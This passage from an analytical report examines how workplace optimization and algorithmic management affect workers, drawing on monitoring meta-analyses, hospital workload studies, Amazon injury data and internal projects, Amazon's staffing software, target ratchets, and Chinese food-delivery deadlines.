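Such experiments can establish cause and effect, because the researchers control what people see and can compare groups that differ only in the software. They also show that a policy trained on recorded behaviour can influence people who weren't in the recordings. But we can't infer from them how large the effect would be at work. It could be smaller, because a driver who depends on the income may keep records and compare them with colleagues, while someone playing for cents has little reason to notice that a square pays out at odd times. It could also be larger, because the driver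 can't leave as easily as someone who can close a browser window, and a dispatch system can affect next week's earnings.

The tasks were also too short to show much about fatigue or pace. People made more mistakes towards the end of 350 trials at a keyboard, but that is very different from physical exhaustion after weeks of ten-hour shifts. The compliance experiments could not detect resentment that builds up slowly, which in the worked model could eventually cancel the gains from pressure. Sagheb's results suggest that a short test will overestimate how long a simple form of steering lasts. They also suggest that adapting may not protect people from a system that predicts how they will adapt.

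Research on electronic monitoring includes people in real jobs, although it mostly studies the effects of being watched rather than steered. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples totaling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance (the average correlation was −0.01). Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, with a correlation of 0.11, whatever the characteristics of the monitoring. If half the people in a study are monitored, that correlation means the average stress of monitored and unmonitored workers differs by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

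A separate meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, covered 70 samples and found the same average correlations for performance and stress. Both reviews draw on the same field of research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sets of data would be.

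A scheduler that learns from its workers has to monitor them in some way, so part of its effect on stress may come from the monitoring, before it steers anyone. If that stress doesn't affect output, an optimizer that maximizes only output has no incentive to reduce it.

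## Studies of workload, pace and injury

How much an optimizer could gain by changing its workers depends on how people respond to workload. In the worked model, a fast week added 30 units of output and each later week lost 10. Those numbers were invented, but researchers in operations management have estimated real ones, mostly in hospitals, where computers log when each task starts and ends.

### Speeding up and slowing down in hospitals

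*The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) tested whether a task takes the same time however busy the workplace is, using two departments of a large American teaching hospital. Planners often assume that it does when they work out how many staff a service needs.

The first was patient transport. A dispatcher assigns each request to a transporter, who moves the patient from one part of the hospital to another. Trips take 13 minutes on average. The researchers analyzed about 17,000 trips and adjusted for the transporter, the route, the equipment and the time of day. They measured load as the share of transporters who were busy, and overwork as the amount by which load over the previous hours had exceeded the shift's average. When load rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time. After four hours with load 10 percentage points above average, trips took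 about 0.9% longer.

Together, these estimates imply that if load rises from its average of 0.76 to 0.86, trips immediately become about 2% quicker, but a little under half of that gain is lost after four hours. Keeping transporters busier would therefore still help a dispatch program minimize trip times over a shift. Transporters already have a reason to speed up when requests pile up, because a tracking system constantly evaluates them, so the program wouldn't have to tell them to hurry.

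The second department was a heart and chest surgery unit with 2,740 patients. Here load was the share of beds in use, and service time was the length of a patient's stay, which averaged 12.9 days. A 10% rise in load shortened stays by about 20%, or about 2% for each 1% of load. But a week at 1% above the usual load lengthened the stays of patients admitted afterwards by about 2%, or six hours, which cancels most or all of the initial reduction.

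Patients also fared worse. A 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the risk of death, and early discharge under load was associated with slightly more deaths after patients had gone home. A scheduler optimized only for patients treated per bed would have no incentive to avoid these deaths. Shorter stays may also mean that the unit sent patients home too soon, without staff working any faster. Kc and Terwiesch also studied transporters partly because transporters can't save time by stopping halfway.

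*Past the Point of Speeding Up* later found an N-shaped relationship between hospital occupancy and length of stay. As a hospital fills, stays get longer, then shorter, then longer again once staff can no longer compensate by working harder. The paper estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals in its sample up to $138 million over 23 months. Data from only moderately busy weeks would cover just the middle of the curve, where stays shorten as load rises. An optimizer trained on that data could push staff past the point where stays start to lengthen again.

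In *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, Powell, Savin and Savva (2012) found that overworked physicians in a trauma department generated less revenue per patient. They looked at how many patients received the "high-severity" status used for reimbursement. A throughput measure doesn't cover this loss, so an optimizer would count it only if it were rewarded for revenue.

None of these studies was an experiment. The transport result is the best evidence that load itself makes people work faster, because the analysis adjusted for who made the trip and which way they went. The evidence that overwork causes deaths is weaker. The researchers adjusted for 19 medical risk factors, but a unit that has been full for a week may also be admitting patients who are sicker in ways those factors don't measure.

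### When the machine sets the pace

Hospital transporters choose how fast they walk, but in machine-paced work the equipment controls when the next item arrives, and a person who falls behind holds up the line. Even on assembly lines, people keep some control over their speed. Kc and Terwiesch cite laboratory experiments from the late 1990s in which workers sped up or slowed down depending on how many unfinished items had collected between them and their neighbors.

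Warehouse robots reduce that control. In a robotic fulfillment center, they carry shelves to a picker who stands at a fixed station. *Human-Centric Order Picking*, a study with a large e-commerce firm, describes the picker's work as "high-intensity, stationary, and repetitive tasks" that often cause physical and mental health problems, and identifies the picker as the bottleneck of the process. In Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026), a Polish article on Amazon's robots, Brad Greenwood of George Mason University says that the robot in effect sets the human pace. The article adds that some natural pauses between tasks disappear because the next products arrive automatically. The time-only policy in Smit's simulation had a similar effect when it cut the pickers' walking and waiting.

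*Human-Centric Order Picking* also proposes an optimizer that predicts each picker's speed and consistency and assigns orders accordingly. In a simulation based on data from the Chinese retailer JD.com, the optimizer left 14.2% fewer items unfulfilled and raised pickers' average productivity by 7.5%. The paper suggests that this would raise pickers' income and help relieve their stress and health problems. The income gain is plausible if pay depends on output, but the health gain doesn't follow, because more picks per hour at a fixed station mean more repetitions, which the paper names as part of the problem.

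Repetition mainly damages muscles, tendons and joints. Amazon says these strains and sprains, called musculoskeletal disorders, made up about 57% of its recordable injuries in 2024.

### Counting injuries

American employers must record a work injury or illness if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. They report these cases to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. The recordable injury rate is

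cases × 200,000 / total hours worked

where 200,000 hours is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A rate of 6 therefore means six recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers.

Most injury cases are either lost-time cases, in which the worker misses at least a day, or light-duty cases, in which the worker stays on the job but can't do the normal tasks. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, calls both kinds "serious" in *Failure to Deliver* (2025), while Amazon usually uses such words only for lost-time cases. Much of the public argument about Amazon comes from this difference.

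The table gives Amazon's rates per 100 full-time workers. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated all of them from OSHA data except the warehouse rates for 2020 to 2023, which come from a Senate staff report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024).

| Year | Warehouses only, all recordable | Warehouses and delivery sites, all recordable | Of these, lost time | Of these, light duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
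| 2020 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

For 2025, Amazon reports a further 16% fall in its US warehouse injury rate, which would bring it to about 5.2, with no change in lost time. AllMind's *'Get back to work'*, a news summary, gives a rate of about 5 for all of Amazon's US operations. Part of the fall may be unrelated to Amazon, because injuries in American private industry fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*.

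Amazon often measures its progress from 2019, when its warehouse injury rate was 9.0. The Senate staff objected that 2019 was an outlier, 24% above 2017. That was a fair criticism of the 2023 figure, but it is weaker now because the current rate of 5.2 is also well below the 2017 rate of about 7.3. Amazon nevertheless missed its target, announced in 2021, of halving its injury rate by 2025.

Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recorded injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.7 at other American warehouses. Light-duty cases account for the whole gap. Amazon had 4.9 light-duty cases and 1.0 lost-time cases per 100 workers, while other warehouses had between 1.3 and 1.6 of each. One possible reason is that Amazon's work causes more strains. Another is that Amazon gives light duty to injured people whom other employers would send home, but that can't be the main reason, because the two kinds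 of case together come to 5.9 at Amazon and 3.0 elsewhere. Other employers might also record a smaller share of their injuries.

An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report under different industry codes. The choice of code does affect how Amazon compares with its industry. In its 2021 data, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse code to the courier code, where its 2023 injury rate was 6.3 against an industry average of 9.7. Amazon also prefers to compare its warehouses with those that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own average 1,400. But nearly 80% of the people in warehouses of that size work for Amazon, so this mostly compares Amazon with itself.

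The Senate staff also allege that Amazon's on-site clinics delay outside treatment, which keeps some injuries below the threshold for recording. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios, in *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024), that there is "zero truth" to the claim of systematic under-reporting. The company also says that an OSHA investigation found only small clerical errors. The gap between Amazon and other warehouses is wider than the figures show if the allegation is right, and narrower if other employers record injuries less carefully than Amazon does.

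### Robots and two kinds of injury

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and traditional fulfillment centers in the working paper *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*. Their data cover more than 140 American warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

According to George Mason University's summary, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, which make people miss work. They had 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to light duty. This increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale.

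With changes of that size, total injuries rise unless at least two thirds of them were originally severe. In Amazon's 2020 figures, lost-time cases were only 44% of lost-time and light-duty cases combined, so the total probably rose. The term "non-severe" is also misleading for many of these injuries. Amazon's 2024 records contain about 1.7 million days of light duty, which averages more than six weeks per injured worker even if everyone who missed work also had light duty afterwards.

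The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic centers called the work "not physically exhausting", but some reported pick rates two to three times higher than at traditional sites. Others described burnout or "zoning out".

The comparison is good evidence that injuries differ between the two kinds of site, and the drop in severe injuries would make sense if robots do the heavy lifting and reduce long walks. But it doesn't show that pace caused the increase in strains. Robots, higher targets and standing in one place are introduced together, so any of them could be the cause. A robotic site that more readily offered injured workers lighter tasks would also record fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones, even if its workers were hurt just as badly.

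Injury counts alone also can't show how much riskier each hour of work becomes in peak weeks, because people work more hours. The Strategic Organizing Center found 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the 770 of the week before, but Amazon requires overtime at such times.

### Project Soteria

Amazon has much better data on this question than any outside researcher. The fullest public account of what it found is the Senate report, which the Democratic-led majority staff of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) wrote after an 18-month investigation. Amazon gave them 285 documents, but no internal emails and none of the data behind its studies, so they had to reconstruct some results from later documents and testimony. The staff were also openly critical of the company.

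In spring 2020, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why. Its analysts used more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables, including the weight people lifted and the number of products they handled per hour.

Amazon had changed two policies that March because of the pandemic. It had stopped disciplining people for working slowly, where normally its software flagged the slowest 5% for a written warning. It had also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. Soteria concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working slowly. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

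The team asked to keep the pause in discipline and to test more generous time off. According to an August 2020 document, leaders declined, preferring proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Amazon did lower the threshold for warnings from 5% to 3% that October, but later raised it back to 5%.

Soteria then studied the "injury-productivity trade-off" by looking for the highest rate at which people could work while the likelihood of injury stayed below a set level. This is constrained optimization, but analysts did it for managers, rather than a program that directs workers. For pickers at robotic sites, the answer was 341 items an hour, up from 282. To keep injuries constant at that speed, Amazon would have had to raise unpaid time off by more than 600% and fill every vacancy. The solution also included many more warnings, although the same document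 linked warnings to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the solution.

In a small trial in 2021, an Amazon warehouse in Washington State moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift for about three months. Musculoskeletal injuries halved. The pick rate fell at first from 300 to 260 items an hour but ended above 300. This is better evidence than a correlation because Amazon changed the work and measured the results. However, the trial covered only one site, and rotation changes which muscles people use as well as how long they work at speed. If the result held elsewhere, many of these injuries would be side effects the company could avoid without losing output.

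In 2022, the team proposed a delay of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot reached a picker or stower. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to review the analysis behind the proposal. Core AI found no significant causal link between speed and injury. In its data, people who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who handled 100. It suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", an intrinsic likelihood of getting hurt. It recommended against the trial of slower robots, and Amazon didn't go ahead with it.

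Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says it never used the work. An economist from Core AI testified that Soteria had failed to control for confounding factors and disputed that the pause in discipline had caused the fall in injuries. The company also cites a Washington State ruling in its favor on the pace of work. The Senate staff reply that Core AI reviewed only the proposal to slow the robots, not the findings on discipline and time off.

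Pain that begins before someone reports an injury could explain both teams' main results. Someone whose shoulder hurts works more slowly, and is more likely to receive a warning for speed and to report an injury soon afterwards. This would produce Soteria's link between warnings and injuries even if warnings did no harm, and Core AI's link between slow work and injuries even if speed did a great deal of harm. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time and that some people may have slowed down before they reported an injury. It also had no data on workers' targets, so it couldn't test whether high targets made them rush.

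Soteria's finding on time off could also partly reflect fewer reports rather than less harm, because a sore worker who can stay home may recover without ever reporting an injury. That recovery may be a real benefit.

A third internal analysis, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injury at robotic warehouses but a weak correlation or none at several other kinds of site. Its authors couldn't explain the difference, and an Amazon witness testified that the analysis left out confounders such as how long people had worked there.

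Amazon also argues more generally that speed doesn't cause injuries, because injuries fell over five years while deliveries got faster. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast warehouse staff work, and the trend doesn't show whether faster pickers get hurt more often.

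### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, Amazon's Project Elderwand estimated how many picks a person's lower back can stand. For pickers at robotic sites, it set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or one every 17 seconds of working time. Pickers at these sites averaged 2,398, or one every 13.5 seconds, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

Elderwand estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. This is exactly the percentage by which picks would have to fall, from 2,398 to 1,940, as if risk were proportional to the number of picks. But the same document estimated that every extra 100 items raises injury risk by only 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce risk by 3% or 4%. The evidence in the document concerns cumulative strain on the back and a statistical association, and doesn't include a trial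 in which people picked less and had fewer injuries.

The team proposed enforcing the limit with software that already suggested short breaks on workers' screens. Workers on course to exceed 1,940 items would receive no new tasks until they had finished a break. Amazon ran a preliminary test. According to the test plan, the aim was to look for disruption to operations, and the sample would be too small to measure any effect on injuries.

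Amazon nevertheless says that the pilot "showed that the intervention was ineffective". By its account, the pilot examined whether forced breaks reduced the pace of work and affected injuries. An Amazon witness in the Washington case gave a narrower reason, that the software couldn't enforce the limit. Because people went on exceeding the limit, the test doesn't show what would happen if they kept to it.

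Amazon chose other measures, including algorithms that direct people to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height. It reports that these reduced cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average and on the shoulder by 7%. Here software changed workers' physical strain for the better, and the company benefits because it doesn't have to slow the pace of work.

### Isolating pace

To show that pace causes injuries, a researcher would have to change the pace at randomly chosen stations and leave the quota, equipment and discipline unchanged. The delay between robots that Soteria proposed in 2022 could have been that experiment. Without such an experiment, the evidence for a causal effect consists of the estimates of back strain, the rotation trial and the fall in injuries in 2020, when several things changed at once. This evidence makes an effect likely, but its size is very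 uncertain.

Turnover makes the size of the effect harder to estimate. Injury rates cover people only while they are employed, so someone who quits with an aching wrist before reporting it is not counted, and the job has not yet strained their replacement. At a company whose annual attrition has exceeded 100%, this could hide many injuries that develop slowly. The workers who stay are also more likely to be those who can tolerate the speed, which may partly explain why Core AI found fewer injuries among fast workers.

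A scheduling program trained on the same records would have the same bias. Because the fastest workers in those records seldom get hurt, the program could assign their pace to newcomers, many of whom would not have lasted long enough to be recorded as fast workers.

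## Documents, interviews and surveys on systems in use

Leaked plans and interviews can help explain why a firm set its pace of work where it did, which injury records seldom show. In them, a system's owners say what they want from it and workers describe how they respond. The most fully documented recent case is software that Amazon is testing to move warehouse staff between jobs.

### Amazon's labor balancing software

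In June 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. About every three minutes, the tool rechecks staffing across the building and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' summary of the report, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Another summary, by goargulaainews.web.app (2026), says the tool first forecasts package volumes and workload. That makes it a planning system, and neither summary mentions learning by trial and error.

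The savings would come from moving people between stations as the workload shifts. Suppose ten people work at two stations, five at each. For the next half hour, one station has enough work for four people and the other has enough for six. If nobody moves, one person is idle at the first station while a backlog grows at the second. Moving that person raises total output by a ninth, from nine people's work to ten. Nobody has to work faster, and the busier station gets help, but the quieter station loses its slack and any rest people took there.

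In the planning documents, Amazon estimated that the tool could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, which suggests the estimate mainly counts hours the company would no longer pay for. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, the savings equal about 3,500 full-time jobs. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not measured productivity. It also said managers stay in charge and the tool only gives them information faster.

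Business Insider's second report, in July, covered managers who did not follow the software's recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the report, describes three connected systems. DOPLERS calculates how many people each area needs, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving people between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records when workers in support roles check in. Amazon planned to extend these systems to dozens of fulfillment and sorting centers in North America and expected them to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

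Some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off. They said the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports another complaint, that the software could pull people away from areas that urgently needed them. Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own area to protect its output. Amazon wrote in an internal document that some warehouses overstaffed areas, exploited loopholes and altered time records to hide hours.

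Hiding hours worked in an area could eventually hurt the workers there. Suppose ten people handle 1,000 packages in an hour, but the manager records only nine of them in that area. The recorded rate is then 111 packages per person instead of 100. A planner that estimated speed from this record would assign nine people to the next 1,000 packages, and they would have to work 11% faster than the original ten. It is unclear from the reports whether Amazon's software estimates speed this way.

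Amazon concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced its decisions. In one planning document, Amazon listed enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Its roadmaps also included a target of fewer manual staffing interventions.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. Its spokesperson said that the company was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, that managers remained responsible for staffing, and that the company would refine the system before using it more widely. Amazon also said that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document, which recorded isolated observations from the pilot and did not describe the current system.

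These statements are compatible with the documents, since a company can leave managers in charge during a test and plan to restrict them afterwards. The documents are good evidence of what some people at Amazon wanted to do, but weaker evidence of what the company did, because July was too early to tell whether it would meet a goal for the end of the year. They also come from staff whose project depended on the software being useful, and who had an obvious reason to blame managers for disappointing results. The reports contain no measurements of fatigue, injuries or resignations among the workers the software moved.

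Amazon had tried something similar in spring 2019, when executives told managers at its BFI4 warehouse to rely on staffing recommendations from a program called AutoFlow, which updated every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint reported that managers could override it if they saw something go wrong but were mostly told to hold back. A former manager recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it", and thought their own team did better than the software. The purpose was to improve AutoFlow, but warehouse staff had to work with its mistakes in the meantime.

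A company profile credits Jatin Kamnani, an engineer in Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics, with a labor planning platform for more than 100 North American sorting centers. The platform is separate from this pilot, but its stated aim is also fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

### Why owners try to change compliance

A recommended move saves nothing if the manager refuses it, so anyone who estimates the value of such software by assuming people follow it will count every override as a loss. The reports don't give Amazon's override rate. If the $193 million is based on full compliance, and managers refused 30% of moves that were all worth the same, the refusals would cost about $58 million a year. The potential loss gives the owners a reason to measure overrides, set a target for reducing them and eventually remove the option to override.

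This is the same incentive to raise compliance as in the worked model, but here people act on it. Amazon's planners decided that managers' discretion was the obstacle. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software had learned to make managers more obedient, or that its calculations include managers' future willingness to follow it.

Whether enforcement would raise output depends on which moves managers refuse. Suppose 80 of 100 recommended moves would each save an hour of labor, and the other 20 would each waste two hours because they pull people out of places that need them. Enforcing all 100 saves 40 hours. If managers refuse 30 moves and half of those are bad, the remaining moves save 55 hours, so enforcement would reduce the savings. If managers refuse 30 at random, about six of those are bad, and the remaining moves save about 28 hours, less than under full enforcement. With these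 numbers, overrides help whenever more than a third of the refused moves are bad.

Amazon's planners wrote that without enforcement they could not really measure how accurate the algorithm was. They had a point, since when a manager refuses a move, nobody finds out what it would have achieved. But a firm could measure this without enforcing every move. It could pick a small random share of the recommendations, have managers carry them out unless they saw a danger, and compare the results with those of similar moves that managers were free to refuse.

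Permanent enforcement would also remove information. Engineers can see from each override that someone on the floor disagreed, and the software in the Alibaba experiment improved because it learned from such disagreements. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations got better, that managers came to trust them, or that the override button no longer works. Managers who can no longer refuse a move may also find it harder to protect a tired crew, although no manager in these accounts gives that as a reason for refusing.

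### How faster work raises the next target

Pace, like compliance, is a part of worker state that owners can change without any learning software. Many firms change it by basing the next target on recent output, so people who work faster now will have to work faster later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The term comes from studies of Soviet factories, where planners raised the target of any factory that exceeded it, so managers learned to hold output back.

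Suppose three pickers handle 90, 100 and 110 items an hour. Each week, the firm sets the target at the previous week's average. Anyone below the target speeds up just enough to reach it, and nobody else changes pace.

| Week | Target | The three pickers' rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90, 100, 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100, 100, 110 | 103.3 |
| 3 | 103.3 | 103.3, 103.3, 110 | 105.6 |
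| 4 | 105.6 | 105.6, 105.6, 110 | 107.0 |

By week ten, the target is above 109, and it keeps approaching 110. A rule based on the average pushes everyone toward the fastest picker's speed as long as people below the average catch up, even though nobody chose that speed as the goal. If the slowest picker quits instead and the firm hires someone who handles 100 items, the average also rises to 103.3, although no individual has sped up. A rule that flags the slowest 5%, as Amazon's did in the period Project Soteria studied, has a similar effect, because there is always a slowest 5%.

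In theory, workers could stop the ratchet by slowing down. If the target depends on each person's own past output, an extra item earns credit this week but raises that person's target next week, so someone who plans to stay gains little. The incentive to hold back is weaker when the target depends on a shared average. In a warehouse with 1,400 pickers, one person who handles 14 more items an hour raises the average by only 0.01 items an hour. Almost all of the extra work required by the higher target falls on colleagues, so each person has a reason to speed up even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. High turnover weakens the incentive further, since people who expect to leave soon won't have to meet the later targets.

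A rising target doesn't prove that there is a ratchet. If a firm moves its shelves closer together, pickers can handle more items with the same effort, and the target may rise for that reason. Demonstrating a ratchet requires either the formula for the target or a record of targets, actual rates and equipment changes over many weeks.

### The European Parliament's visit to Amazon

In late October 2026, seven members of the European Parliament's employment committee visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026) describes their report on the visits. The delegation found that management's account of working conditions differed starkly from those of workers and union leaders, who raised concerns about surveillance, algorithmic management and rising targets. According to the report,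 the members' own observations confirmed physically demanding work and "an intensified pace of work linked to work automation".

Li Andersson, the Finnish left-wing politician who chairs the committee, wrote in *Europe vs. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk* (2026) that Amazon calculates its performance targets from averages, so that "the faster you work, the faster you will have to work". Workers also reported that when they slowed down to catch their breath or because of a technical fault, a manager came and asked them to go faster.

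*Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* (Andersson 2026), an article with Johannes Anttila, recounts that managers denied monitoring individuals and called the criticism a misunderstanding. They said that Amazon measures processes, not individual employees, and that supervisors naturally help anyone who falls behind. To help, though, a supervisor must first know who has fallen behind. At a small station, the supervisor might notice without any data, but in a building with over a thousand people, it is hard to see how this would work without some record of individual speed.

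The visitors saw some of the tools that press workers to work faster. Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026) quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak describing a screen that counts down the seconds after a worker scans an item. At the highly automated site, employees could also compete in a game to see who was fastest. When someone in Dortmund asked what happens to workers who miss their targets, they were told that there are only neutral feedback talks.

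Adrian Zempel, who chairs the works council that represents employees in Dortmund, disagreed that these talks were neutral and said that employees experience them as a serious consequence. He said that in the United States, Canada and Poland, missing a target sometimes leads to an automated warning, which German labor law doesn't allow. If so, a researcher could compare German and Polish Amazon warehouses with the same equipment and targets to find out how much the automated warnings affect pace and injuries. The researcher would also have to adjust for differences between the countries in wages, unions and sick pay.

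The delegation did not establish how Amazon calculates its targets, and Andersson acknowledged that its members couldn't form a clear picture of how the company used technology and data. At a press conference, Andersson said that algorithmic management is hard to identify and even harder to assess, and that labor inspectors had concluded the same. pb.pl's *Europosłowie ocenili warunki pracy w magazynach Amazona w Niemczech i Polsce* (2026), an article published in partnership with the Parliament, quotes these remarks. Andersson added that workers don't know what data Amazon collects, what it does with the data or how it sets productivity norms. 24Kurier's *Europejska Komisja Zatrudnienia i Spraw Socjalnych* (2026), a sponsored article about the Polish visit, reports the same complaint about individual performance ratings.

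The visit is therefore good evidence that workers at these sites experience rising targets and don't understand them. It is weak evidence for the ratchet itself, because the delegation couldn't check the account that targets follow averages. Workers who don't know how Amazon sets the norms could only have inferred this from experience.

The members also spent two days at the warehouses, accompanied by managers who knew they were coming, which probably made conditions look better than usual. But several of the members had criticized Amazon for years and wanted new EU rules, so they were not neutral observers. The centre-left S&D Group's *S&Ds*, a press release on the visit, states that automation has generally made the work more intense. The Parliament's delegation couldn't have measured that in two days, although the claim fits the higher pick rates that workers at robotic sites reported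 in the American research.

Amazon told The Brussels Times that it was proud of its pay and working conditions and that policymakers should consider the full picture. In remarks to the same committee, Amazon said that about half of its German logistics employees had stayed for more than five years, and that it would be foolish and uneconomical not to provide good jobs. This is the replacement-cost argument from the worked model. Workers who stay also have more reason to resist a ratchet, because they will have to meet the later targets. But the figure covers German logistics employees as a whole, so it provides little evidence about pickers or about the half who have been there for less time. People may also stay in an exhausting job because they have no better one.

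### Delivery times on Meituan and Ele.me

Food delivery in China is a clearer example of a ratchet, because the platforms gave riders an explicit deadline for every order. In 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published Lai Youxuan's investigation (known in English as *Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System*) of the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. According to Jin Zhuangzhuang, who had managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, Meituan's maximum time for a three-kilometer delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

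The platforms' software estimated delivery times from records of earlier deliveries. Riders who expected to be late, and to lose pay for it, rode faster, ran red lights or took the wrong side of the road. The software recorded their faster times but not the red lights they ran, so its later estimates became shorter.

Krueger and colleagues' term "auto-induced distributional shift" describes this loop well. Predicting delivery times does not require making anyone hurry. But once the platform turns the prediction into a deadline with a penalty, riders change their behavior, and the program is then trained on that behavior. The program can therefore keep shortening deadlines for years, even though its designers reward it only for accuracy.

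Hurrying was probably only one cause of the fall from 60 to 38 minutes. Over the same years, the platforms improved their routes and the matching of orders to riders, and a busier network can put a rider closer to each restaurant. Interviews with riders can show that people broke traffic rules to meet deadlines, but not how much of the 22-minute reduction came from doing so.

Ele.me responded within days of the article by announcing a button that would let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. Critics objected that Ele.me was asking customers to solve a problem its own deadlines had created. In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies told delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for assessing riders.

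That September, Meituan explained how it calculated its estimated delivery times. The software produced four times for each order. One was predicted by a model of past deliveries, and the other three were protective times that took account of distance, the stages of a delivery and the characteristics of the city. The rider got the longest of the four. For example, if the model predicted 30 minutes but the distance calculation gave 36, the rider had 36 minutes.

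Using the longest time as the deadline limits how far faster deliveries can shorten it, because the deadline can't fall below the largest protective time. This limit holds only while that protective time doesn't depend on riders' recent speed. If engineers recalculate it every few months from the same delivery records, the minimum deadline will fall too, but more slowly.

Meituan has since announced that it will stop fining riders for late deliveries and limit how long they can work in a day. Without fines, a short delivery-time estimate gives riders less reason to take risks. But riders paid per order still have a reason to hurry. A platform can increase the pressure by lowering the pay per order or giving riders more orders at once, and the published rule for deadlines covers neither change.

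The estimation software is the closest of these cases to a learning system that changes its workers, because it learned from riders' speed and its estimates affected that speed. But it only made predictions. People at the platforms chose to use them as deadlines and to fine riders who missed them. Nobody has shown that the software produced shorter estimates because they increased its reward.

### Scores for the risk of a union

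Some software predicts whether workers will organize. Press reports describe an Amazon system called Atlas that scores workplaces for union risk. Andersson cites media reports that Amazon sorts workplaces into risk categories, based partly on how likely their workers are to unionize, and notes that Amazon's representatives denied doing so. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, writes that a Canadian labor board obtained internal documents about how the company tracks workers. The article is advocacy, but both sides can test documents that reach a labor board in a way they can't test an anonymous leak.

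Amazon's grocery chain Whole Foods had an earlier system of this kind. Business Insider reported in 2020 that the chain scored its stores on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union office. Most of these measures describe a store and its surroundings, so a store can score high before anyone there has mentioned a union.

A score that predicts union organizing becomes part of an attempt to change workers only when managers act on it. A company that judged those managers by whether the score went down would reward them for making workers less inclined to organize. They could do that by fixing the problems that make workers want a union, or by making workers afraid to join one.

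Scheduling software could weaken workers' bargaining power without scoring them. Andersson and Anttila repeat an accusation that Amazon diverts packages between sites to limit the effect of strikes. A person may be choosing to do this, but an ordinary routing program that maximizes on-time deliveries could also do it. The program would send fewer packages to any site where it forecast delays, including delays from a strike, so the strike would cost the company less. This is a harm as a means, because the gain comes from making the strike less effective, and it could happen even if the program's designers never considered unions.

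### Games that workers and managers play

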